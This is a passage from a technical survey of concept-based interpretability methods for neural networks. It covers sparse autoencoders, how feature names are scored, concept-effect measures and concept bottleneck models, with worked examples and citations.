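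A dictionary that is too small, or a $k$ that is too low, causes a large reconstruction error. If the refund example allowed only one active unit, the error would rise from 0.01 to 1.01 and the description would omit the waiting. If $k$ is too high, the autoencoder can combine many units to rebuild each input, and the individual units need not be meaningful. Klotz and colleagues used $k = 32$ because the bird photographs had 32 annotated properties on average, and moderate values near this worked best. Few datasets have such annotations. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of active units made little difference when they used the units to steer Gemma, so the choice of $k$ may matter less in that setting.

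The probe dataset limits what any of these methods can find. A rare property contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may not learn a unit for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every barber in the photographs held scissors, nobody could tell from them whether the barber unit responded to the person or to the scissors. An analyst can check for this by running the unit on a second dataset and seeing whether it still seems to represent the same thing.

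Finally, the analyst can look for features class by class or for all classes together. Class-by-class methods like ACE and CRAFT give short lists of features, but vegetation may turn up separately for chain saws, shovels and lawnmowers, and the analyst has to notice that it is the same feature. An autoencoder trained on all classes has a single set of units, so the analyst can compare classes directly but must work out which of thousands of units matter for which class.

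Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, try to get both advantages by training a table of units and classes together with the autoencoder. The table has a fixed total number of assignments. One unit can belong to a single breed of cat and another to a dozen classes. For a photograph of class $c$, training rewards a high value of

$$s_c = \frac{|S \cap F_c|}{|S|}$$

where $S$ is the set of active units and $F_c$ the set assigned to the class. (The actual calculation uses gradual weights, so that the network can learn from it.) If a photograph of a Siamese cat activates eight units and six of them belong to that class, the score is 0.75. On ImageNet, the finished table agreed closely with one calculated separately from held-out images. However, the class labels now help to shape the units. For someone explaining the model this is a drawback, because a tidy set of cat units may reflect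 the labels more than the model's own distinctions.

### Different runs, different features

Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, and the random seed affects which features they find. To measure this effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same texts in the same order and changed only the seed. After training, they paired units across the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity of their directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

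Only 42% of the units were shared between runs. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the units in an average run, or some 11,500, appeared in none of the other eight runs.

Many of the unshared units are readable, not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted quite accurately where it would be active. Its partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Shared units were easier to describe on average, but each run evidently misses some features that another run finds.

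The agreement also depends on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more units or allowed more of them to be active, and rose when they trained for longer. Autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the unit values agreed more than those with the top-k rule. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found more than 90% of units shared. The problem therefore gets worse with the large dictionaries that people need for large models.

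Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. I think this also applies to global explanations, so a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

 An analyst who needs a dependable list can train several autoencoders and give more weight to the units that recur.

Even a single run can spread one concept over several units, which is called feature splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which might need one unit for the stripes and another for the belly. They found that using up to three units per property consistently matched the annotations better than using the best single unit. Splitting makes a concept look less important than it is, because each unit carries only part of its effect, much as synonyms in a word list divide an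 idea's score.

In feature absorption, a general unit stays inactive for some examples it should cover because a more specific unit covers them. Paulo and Belrose describe a case that Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024, in which a unit for words starting with L can stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own unit. The limit on active units encourages this, because a single unit whose direction includes both the animal and the initial letter uses one place instead of two. In the reviews, a unit for complaints might stay inactive for complaints about refunds. Someone who looked only at the complaint unit would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat these reviews as complaints. The missing cases are easy to overlook because the examples that do activate the unit all look right.

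### Making the features more stable

Fel, Lubana and colleagues found the same instability in image models and tried to reduce it. An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, including where the model never produces activations. Their archetypal autoencoder builds each direction from real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 typical activations found by clustering the data. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of these activations. $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets the directions differ from these averages.

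They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between paired directions from different runs. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 units.

| Method | Variance reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on unit values | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex factorisation, a relative of CRAFT's method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal autoencoder with correction | 89.3% | 0.93 |

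The archetypal version is as stable as the older factorisation and rebuilds the activations about as well as the top-k version. However, part of the gain in stability may come from the starting point. In Fel, Lubana and colleagues' pseudocode, each unit starts at one of the typical activations instead of at a random direction. If all runs use the same typical activations, they also start from the same place, so we would expect their results to be more alike.

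Stable features can still be the wrong ones, so the team also tested whether the method recovers known objects. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked for each object whether some unit indicated its presence. With DINOv2, the top-k autoencoder averaged 81% accuracy and the archetypal one 94%. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because each object in a set of 20 is missing from 80% of the collages, so a unit that never switched on would be right 80% of the time. The archetypal autoencoder's advantage is therefore substantial, although collages are much simpler than ordinary photographs.

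### Comparisons with simpler methods

On the same collages, principal component analysis, a standard technique more than a century old, reached 80%, almost the same as the top-k autoencoder. Results like this have led researchers to ask whether sparse autoencoders are worth the effort.

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (2025), which tests how well different methods can make a language model bring up a given concept. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than fixing the value of a unit in a sparse autoencoder, and other simple methods also beat the autoencoder.

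Jørgensen and Hansen partly answered *AxBench* with an experiment on Stack Exchange tags. When they used labelled posts to choose the units, steering came close to the score that *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but still did worse than prompting. The comparison with the original result is not quite even, because they tuned the steering strength separately for each unit, while *AxBench* used one strength for all. Their tags were probably also easier than the original concepts, since prompting scored higher with them. But easier tags alone would not explain why steering almost matched prompting in how well the answers included the concept. Poor labels and poor selection of units seem to have caused much of the original failure.

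*SAEBench* (2025) covers a wider range of uses, with tests for absorption, for removing knowledge from a model and for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Stępień and colleagues used one of its tests, which checks how selectively intervening on the units affects individual classes. They report better separation when class labels had guided the training. Labels also helped in Jørgensen and Hansen's results.

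If labels are available, though, a simple linear classifier may be enough. Klotz and colleagues trained one directly on CLIP's activations for each annotated property of the birds, and every autoencoder scored well below these classifiers. If a few dozen examples of a suspected shortcut are available, a concept activation vector is therefore a more sensible choice than an autoencoder.

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons mostly test the wrong task. Prompts and linear classifiers require someone to name the concept first, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts nobody asked about, such as a dog's shadow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in whose title Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using the method to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Jørgensen and Hansen take a similar view, describing steering as controlled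 damage to the model that is of little use in a product but valuable to researchers who want to check what a unit represents.

This defence is convincing against prompting but not against single neurons, which don't need a list of concepts either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how language models arrive at their outputs and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as the units of sparse autoencoders. Neurons also require no additional training and are the same for everyone who studies the model, whereas an autoencoder's units depend partly on its random seed. A sparse description can still be hard to read if its neurons respond to several unrelated things. An analyst looking for unknown features could reasonably start with the neurons and train an autoencoder only if too many neurons are unreadable.

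## Naming the learned features

A column in a table, such as "income" in the lender's data, has a name before anyone trains a model, but a learned feature has only a number, such as unit 7,342. The analyst has to work out what the feature responds to.

A wrong name for a feature can mislead readers even when its effect has been measured correctly. Suppose a classifier of customer reviews gives a higher complaint score whenever unit 7,342 is active, and the analyst measures the increase accurately. The unit responds to customers who are still waiting for something, but the analyst calls it "refunds" because most of the examples happened to mention one. Anyone who reads the summary will expect the model to treat "they sent my refund the next day" as a complaint.

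### Names from examples and labelled images

The simplest way to name a feature is to describe what its strongest examples share, but these examples may not be typical. If a feature responds strongly to penalty shoot-outs and moderately to all other football, its strongest examples will make it look specific to shoot-outs. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited in Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), found that explanations also depend on the dataset from which the strongest examples are drawn. It is safer to include weaker examples and a second dataset.

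Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the comparison for image models. It needs photographs in which people have labelled the regions that show each concept. For each feature, the program marks the pixels where the feature is most active and compares them with the regions for every label. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe its score, intersection over union:

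$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels with both the feature and the label}}{\text{pixels with the feature, the label or both}}$$

If a feature is active on 1,000 pixels, people labelled 1,500 pixels as "wheel", and 800 pixels are in both groups, the score is the 800 shared pixels divided by the 1,700 pixels in either group, or about 0.47. The feature gets the label with the highest score. A feature whose concept is missing from the labels gets a wrong name, so a watermark feature might be named "grass".

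CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) names features without labelled image regions. The analyst supplies a list of words and a set of photographs, and CLIP scores how well each word fits each photograph. The method then gives each feature the word whose scores across the photographs most closely match the feature's activations. Adding a word takes little work, so the list can be long. But CLIP scores whole photographs, so it may be hard to tell "snow" from "skis" if the two usually appear together, and CLIP's mistakes carry over to the names.

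### Generated images

An analyst can also generate an image that activates the feature. A program starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to raise the activation, usually under a constraint that keeps the result similar to a natural photograph.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) turns such images into words. For one photograph, the method selects the six neurons or autoencoder units that contribute most to the predicted class and generates an image that activates all six. It translates the classifier's activations for this image into CLIP's with a linear map and chooses the closest of 130 candidate descriptions. For a photograph of a cat with cushions, this method gave "whisker spots", whereas an earlier method that translated the whole photograph gave "cushions". These explanations are local,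 but the same steps could name a single unit.

They also tested whether the generated images preserved what mattered for the prediction. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. A vision transformer did so for only 11% of the images made from its neurons, but for 99% of those made from autoencoder units. The candidate descriptions are a weaker part of the method, because 100 of the 130 come from a language model that is given only the predicted class and may omit shortcuts. The other 30 come from a model that is also given the photograph.

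In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the image generated for a unit showed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs. A developer could use this to hide a shortcut from an auditor. They also found that unaltered networks process generated images very differently from natural ones, so a name based on a generated image needs checking on real photographs even if nobody has tampered with the network.

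### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can inspect 131,000 features by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. The language model receives a small sample of texts from across a feature's range of activations and writes a description of about 10 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

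These descriptions can be far too broad. On Neuronpedia, a website that collects features and their descriptions, one feature was described as being about web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature at all, while texts written to fit a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

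A feature's name may fit badly because the description is poor or because the feature itself is flawed. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. A description may miss a word ending, topic or tone that all the examples share, and a better description can fix that. But if a feature is active on texts with nothing in common, no description will fit. Feature splitting can also be arbitrary, so the analyst has to compare similar features. For example, two features might each respond to a random half of mathematical terms.

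Kim, Lee and colleagues had three language models describe each of 16,384 features and treated agreement between the models as a sign of reliability. The models may share biases, so people label a selection of the features by hand, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest.

### Describing a dataset with HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use automatic descriptions to find properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, works as follows:

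1. Turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with an existing model, and train a top-k autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the units, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and keep the remaining units.
3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three descriptions, and keep the one that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

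The result is a list of short phrases. In one dataset, the website Upworthy had randomly shown each reader one of two headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer.

The descriptions can also supply context that a word list lacks. An earlier study of speeches in the US Congress linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, but a reader can't tell whether the speakers approved of the companies. The corresponding description from HypotheSAEs mentioned criticism of oil companies. Across headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 descriptions significantly predicted the outcome on new texts, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods.

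HypotheSAEs describes the labels in a dataset, not a model. For example, readers may dislike questions in headlines, but a model trained to predict clicks may not have learned this. To explain the click model, the analyst has to use its predictions instead of the labels as the outcome in step 2. Even then, the features come from a separate embedding model. As with a surrogate model, the result shows which texts receive high predictions but not what the click model computes internally.

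### Scoring a name

Researchers test a name by having a judge, usually another language model, use the name alone to predict which texts activate the feature. None of these texts were used to choose the name. Recall is the share of the activating texts that the judge picks out, and precision is the share of the texts it picks out that activate the feature.

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 texts and an analyst names it "sport". The judge picks out 300 texts about sport, including 95 of the 100 on which the feature is active. Recall is 95 / 100 = 0.95 and precision is 95 / 300, or about 0.32, so the name is too broad. The table compares "sport" with two other names. The last column shows the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

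| Name | Texts picked out | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 300 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| football | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| penalty shoot-outs | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

"Football" is clearly the best name, but recall alone would favour "sport", and precision alone would favour "penalty shoot-outs".

The broad name also distorts the feature's apparent effect. Suppose the model gives the 100 active texts an average score of 0.9 and the others 0.3, a difference of 0.6. Texts about sport then average 0.49 and the rest 0.30, a difference of only 0.19. For football, the difference is 0.53. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how far the two differences can diverge when the scores lie between 0 and 1:

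$$\big|S_{\text{name}} - S_{\text{feature}}\big| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(p_{\text{name}}, p_{\text{feature}})}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the difference, $p_{\text{name}}$ is the share of texts that the name does not apply to, and $p_{\text{feature}}$ is the share on which the feature is inactive. The limit is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, for "football". For "sport" it is 0.68 / 0.7, or about 0.98, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of sport from the effect measured for the feature.

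The result also depends on the test texts. Many tests use similar numbers of active and inactive texts. With all 100 active texts and 100 random inactive ones, only about 23 of the inactive texts would be about sport, and the precision of "sport" would rise to about 0.81. If the 100 inactive texts were all near misses, such as reports on tennis and cycling, its precision would be 95 / 195, or about 0.49. Near misses help reveal when a name is too broad, but the analyst needs a random sample of all texts to estimate how often the name would mislead a reader.

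A judge can instead write new texts from the name and check whether they activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likens this test to precision and the matching of known active examples to recall. Writing new texts showed that the web development description was wrong, but it would not show that "penalty shoot-outs" is too narrow a name for the football feature, because every new text about a shoot-out would activate that feature.

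### Which scores pass basic checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores fall when a correct name is made too narrow or too broad. In one test, they randomly removed half the inputs from the list of those to which the name applies, as if the name were too narrow. In the other, they added as many wrong inputs to the list as there were right ones, as if it were too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in both tests.

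Only five scores clearly passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because adding wrong inputs never lowered it. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) also failed, mostly because they work badly for rare features. If a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts and the name picks out those 10 plus 10 wrong ones, precision is 0.5, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive texts, is still 0.9995.

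The choice of test inputs can make even a good score fail. In a simulation test, the judge predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. To save computation, researchers often run this test on a mixture of random inputs and those that activate the feature most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, with this mixture, correlation no longer reliably detected overly broad names. They also used units whose correct names they knew to measure how consistently each score ranked correct names above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but reached only 0.66 with the mixture.

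Passing these tests doesn't make a score repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly in two language models while changing the texts, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. When they only drew a new sample of examples from the same texts, this share was about zero for simulation scores in both models. A low share can partly mean that the features are about equally easy to describe, but the ten highest-scoring features also overlapped between repeats little more than chance would predict. Averages over all features changed much less, so a published average can look dependable when the scores of individual features are not.

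Detection, in which the judge decides whether a whole text activates the feature, was the steadiest score overall. But van der Ben and colleagues measured it by AUC on strong examples and random inactive ones, and AUC is one of the scores that failed to identify broad names. The detection score could therefore consistently be higher for "sport" than for "football".

Detection also ignores how strongly the feature responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used 80 artificial features with known rules and paired each correct description with one that swapped strong and moderate activation. Scores based only on whether a feature is active were much worse at identifying the correct description than a score that used activation strength.

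Klotz and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well image features matched human annotations. This score fell clearly when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders. Another score, based on the similarity of the images that activate a unit most, barely changed, although its inventors did not design it to judge whole autoencoders. Trusting a feature's name just because its strongest examples look alike is therefore risky.

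A judge may also do well without using the description. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In these tests, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Most of the active examples were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

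Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random, the rule's accuracy dropped to 0.880, and its lead over the language models could have been chance. A second rule, which only counted the marks and so didn't depend on their positions, still reached 0.969. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they may have judged the descriptions as intended. But a score on such a test is weak evidence for a name if a rule that ignores the name can score higher.

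Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score and repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled, so that each feature gets the wrong one. In a simulation test on ordinary passages cut at random points, one judge scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The drop shows that the judge was using the descriptions, but a correlation of 0.331 means that they left most of the variation in the features' activations unexplained.

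## Measuring which features drive predictions and writing the summary

Once the features have names, an analyst can build a table with one row per text or photograph and one column per feature. Each cell holds the strength of one feature in one example, such as 2.0 for refunds in one review. If the names are accurate, a column again means the same thing in every row, and the tabular methods become useful. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They score each image for a list of concepts, then treat the rest as a tabular problem and fit boosted trees, a standard model for tables.

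Income was an input to the lender's model, but the analyst computes the feature columns in this table from the model's activations or with another network. Changing a value in the table therefore doesn't affect the model. To measure a feature's effect, the analyst has to change the input or the activations and run the model again. Without this step, a ranking shows only which features accompany a prediction.

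### A table of news articles

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for exploring such a table, in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main example is a language model that sorts articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 units on the activations from one layer of the model, which computes 768 per token, and allowed 8 units to be active per token. An article activates a feature if at least one of its tokens does, and the feature's strength in that article is its highest value among the tokens.

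The tool ranks the features because 6,144 are too many to inspect one by one. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix, which counts the articles that activate the feature by predicted and true class. The user picks a combination of true and predicted class, such as Sci/Tech articles that the model labels Business. Suppose a feature is active in 200 articles and the model makes this mistake in 30 of them, or 15%. If the model makes it in only 2% of all articles, the feature is worth inspecting. The user can also rank features by the share of articles labelled Sports, or by the share of errors of any kind.

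Like the average rule for words, these percentages favour rare features, so the tool also displays how often each feature is active.

For a single feature, SAEfarer sorts the articles into bins by the feature's strength and plots the average predicted probability of each class in each bin. For one feature that responds to sports statistics, the probability of Sports is high at every strength. The plot resembles a partial dependence curve, but each bin contains different articles, so the plot also reflects the influence of whatever else those articles have in common, such as team names.

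Weak activations need especially careful interpretation. For example, one feature responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general, while another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also weakly to the verb "shuttled". SAEfarer's rankings treat strong and weak activations alike, which Kerrigan and colleagues list as a limitation. An analyst could repeat the ranking with a minimum activation strength and see whether the order changes.

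Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour on the news model and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. They wanted to read whole articles, because they often couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the model or the label was wrong. Most also wanted to see all the features active in a text, and some doubted the quality of the autoencoder.

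### Association and effect

Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that their rankings show only correlation. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label 1,000 photographs as boats. If a water feature is active in 900 of them, it would rank near the top by association. But removing water from those 900 photographs might change the label in only 18, or 2%. That would suggest the classifier recognises boats mostly by something else that usually appears with water.

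*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept $C$ as a difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect} = E[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output. The term $do$ means that someone makes the concept present or absent in every example, instead of sorting the examples by whether they already contain it. If the average boat probability is 0.31 with water in every photograph and 0.29 with water in none, the effect is 0.02. The effect is the difference between two points on a partial dependence curve.

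A small effect doesn't prove that the classifier ignores water. Either the hull or the water may be enough for the label "boat", in which case removing only one changes nothing. The label may also stay the same while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.70. The analyst should therefore remove water and hull together, and record changes in probability as well as in the label.

### Removal, gradients and sensitivity indices

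Removing a feature from the activations is the most direct way to measure its effect. For a unit in a sparse autoencoder, the analyst subtracts the unit's contribution and runs the remaining layers. In the refund example, the activations were (1.54, 1.28, 1.00), and the refund unit had a value of 2 with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Subtracting their product, (1.6, 1.2, 0), leaves (−0.06, 0.08, 1.00), which is almost entirely "waiting". It is better to subtract from the original activations than from the autoencoder's reconstruction, because the reconstruction error could also change the prediction.

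Removing a single feature is harder when directions overlap. Suppose water has the direction (1, 0), hull has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph has the activations (2, 2). The dot products give a strength of 2 for water and 2.8 for hull. Subtracting the water component leaves (0, 2), which also reduces hull to 1.6, so a lower boat score might be due to the weaker hull feature.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for removing a concept while keeping the other listed concepts constant. In this example, the method changes the activations to (0, 3.5), which removes the water and keeps the hull at 2.8. But it also raises the second activation from 2 to 3.5, and the network may never produce such activations for a real photograph. Correlated columns caused the same problem in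 tables.

The method is compared with two older ones, SPLiCE and LEACE. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and then leaves one out. For VGG19, a convolutional network, the rewriting often changed the prediction even before a direction was left out. LEACE needs examples labelled for the concept. It changes the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept, but a later non-linear layer may still detect it.

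Gradients measure the effect of a very small change instead. TCAV uses only their sign, while other methods multiply the gradient by the concept's strength, which assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to full removal. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats both removal and gradient methods as ordinary attribution, applied to concepts instead of pixels. It shows that several methods, including removal and gradient times strength, reach the best possible scores on three faithfulness measures when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. Only a linear step follows that layer, so removing a concept changes the class score by exactly its gradient times its strength. In earlier layers, the methods' results can differ.

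CRAFT, which varies all the concepts at random, measures their importance with Sobol indices, a type of sensitivity index. The total Sobol index of concept $j$ is

$$T_j = \frac{E\left[\text{Var}(s \mid \text{all concepts except } j)\right]}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the class score. Suppose the boat score is 1 if a photograph contains a hull, water or both, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph with both, removing either one changes nothing. Now the analyst switches each concept on or off at random, which gives the score a variance of 0.1875. When water is off, the hull decides the score, and the variance is 0.25. When water is on, the hull makes no difference, and the variance is 0. The average is 0.125, so the hull's index is 0.125 / 0.1875, or about 0.67. Water has the same index. The two add up to more than 1 because each includes their interaction.

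The index reveals influence that removing one concept at a time misses. But it assumes that the concepts can vary independently, requires many runs of the model, and doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. Removal is easier to explain in a summary, so it is sensible to report the removal results and use the index to check features whose removal seems to have no effect.

### What the listed concepts leave out

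When concepts interact, each can have an average effect of zero even if together they fully determine the output. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present. Suppose there are two independent concepts, each present in half the examples. Adding or removing either one in every example leaves the average output at 0.5, so each has an average effect of zero.

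A list of concepts can also simply be too short. The lender's file contained every input to the model, but a list of concepts may omit much of what a network uses. To measure this, Yeh and colleagues train a small network that turns the concept strengths back into activations. They run the model's remaining layers on these activations and compare the accuracy with that of the complete model:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{random}}}$$

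Here $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy possible using only the concepts, $a_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own accuracy, and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If a classifier with four equally common classes is right 91% of the time, and 80% of the time using only the concepts, completeness is (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.91 − 0.25), or about 0.83. In the odd-number example, listing nine of the ten concepts gives a completeness of 0, because the output always depends on the missing one.

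Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness score among the concepts, as SHAP divides a prediction among columns, and call this method ConceptSHAP. In the odd-number example with two concepts, completeness is 0 with either concept alone and 1 with both, so each concept receives 0.5 even though its average effect is zero.

A high completeness score still doesn't show that the model uses the listed concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for one yes-or-no concept and a model with two outputs, the main term depends only on how well the concept predicts the output. Suppose the boat classifier labels half the photographs as boats, water appears in 90% of these and 10% of the others, and removing the water hardly ever changes the label. Someone who knew only whether a photograph contained water could still guess its label correctly 90% of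 the time.

The score also tends to rise with the number of concepts, because with enough directions, even random ones, the small network could rebuild the activations almost exactly. An analyst should therefore also compute the score for the same number of random directions. Yeh and colleagues count agreement with the correct labels, but counting agreement with the model's predictions would be better, because a summary has to explain the model's mistakes too.

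### Models built from concepts

A developer who can choose the model can avoid some of these measurements. A concept bottleneck model computes the class from concept scores, so the analyst can read each concept's contribution from the final step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports accuracy similar to that of standard networks on two tasks. On one, grading knee X-rays, a bottleneck model matched a standard model with about a quarter of the training data. Users can also correct a concept the model got wrong, which often improves the final prediction.

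The contributions are only meaningful if each concept score reflects its concept and nothing else. During training, a score for "beak" may also pick up information about the background, a problem called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that correcting several concepts can even increase the error, and attributes this to leakage. Restricting each score to yes or no reduces leakage, but in tests reported in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with this restriction started with lower accuracy and improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts.

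Many bottleneck models are also too long to read. Bénard and colleagues cite a linear model with about 50 concepts for each of ten classes, while other researchers recommend about five. Short linear models are often inaccurate because a concept's effect on the class score is rarely linear. As a concept gets stronger, the score typically hardly changes at first, then rises or falls sharply around the point where the concept becomes recognisable, and then levels off.

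Bénard and colleagues therefore give each concept a curve:

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j f_{c,j}(z_j)$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $z_j$ is the similarity between the image and the description of concept $j$, computed by CLIP or a similar model and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method fits boosted trees to the concept scores and uses the Hoeffding decomposition to split the trees' output into one curve per concept. In satellite images, for example, the curve for "on-ramps and off-ramps" rises steeply for the class "highway".

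The test for irrelevant concepts added artificial ones whose scores mixed the real concepts' scores with noise. The table gives the results with an average of five concepts per class.

| Dataset | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Hoeffding | Artificial concepts among those chosen, linear | Artificial concepts among those chosen, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (10 types of land in satellite images) | 83.0% | 86.4% | 50% | 0% |
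| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 41.2% | 60.5% | 72% | 3.8% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 44.1% | 40.4% | 72% | 24% |

The linear models had a similar problem with the original concepts. One treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "sea and lake", probably because its weights for correlated concepts compensated for each other. The curves did worse on the birds, where each class had only about 30 images. Accuracy on ImageNet was low with either method, which is a serious drawback even though the explanations are short.

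The method can also serve as a surrogate for an existing model. Bénard and colleagues fitted it to a detector that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. With ten concepts per class, it explained 73 to 80% of the variance in the detector's class scores, compared with 61 to 66% for a linear version. As with HypotheSAEs, the features come from a separate model, so the result doesn't show how the detector computes its scores. A summary based on this surrogate should report the 20 to 27% of the variance it does not reproduce.

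*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into the classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so nothing can bypass its features. The network's B-cos layers multiply their inputs by weights that depend on the image and add no constants, so each class score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

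All classes share the same features, which helps explain errors. In a basketball photograph that the network classified as volleyball, features for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. Class scores fell faster when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features in order of their contributions than when they ordered the features by gradients or Sobol indices.

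Thirty-eight volunteers also rated how interpretable the features were on a five-point scale. They rated 200 randomly chosen features far higher than 60 of the network's ordinary channels. Heat maps showing where a feature was active raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. The published comparison focuses on features that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, so some of the increase may be chance. Features selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

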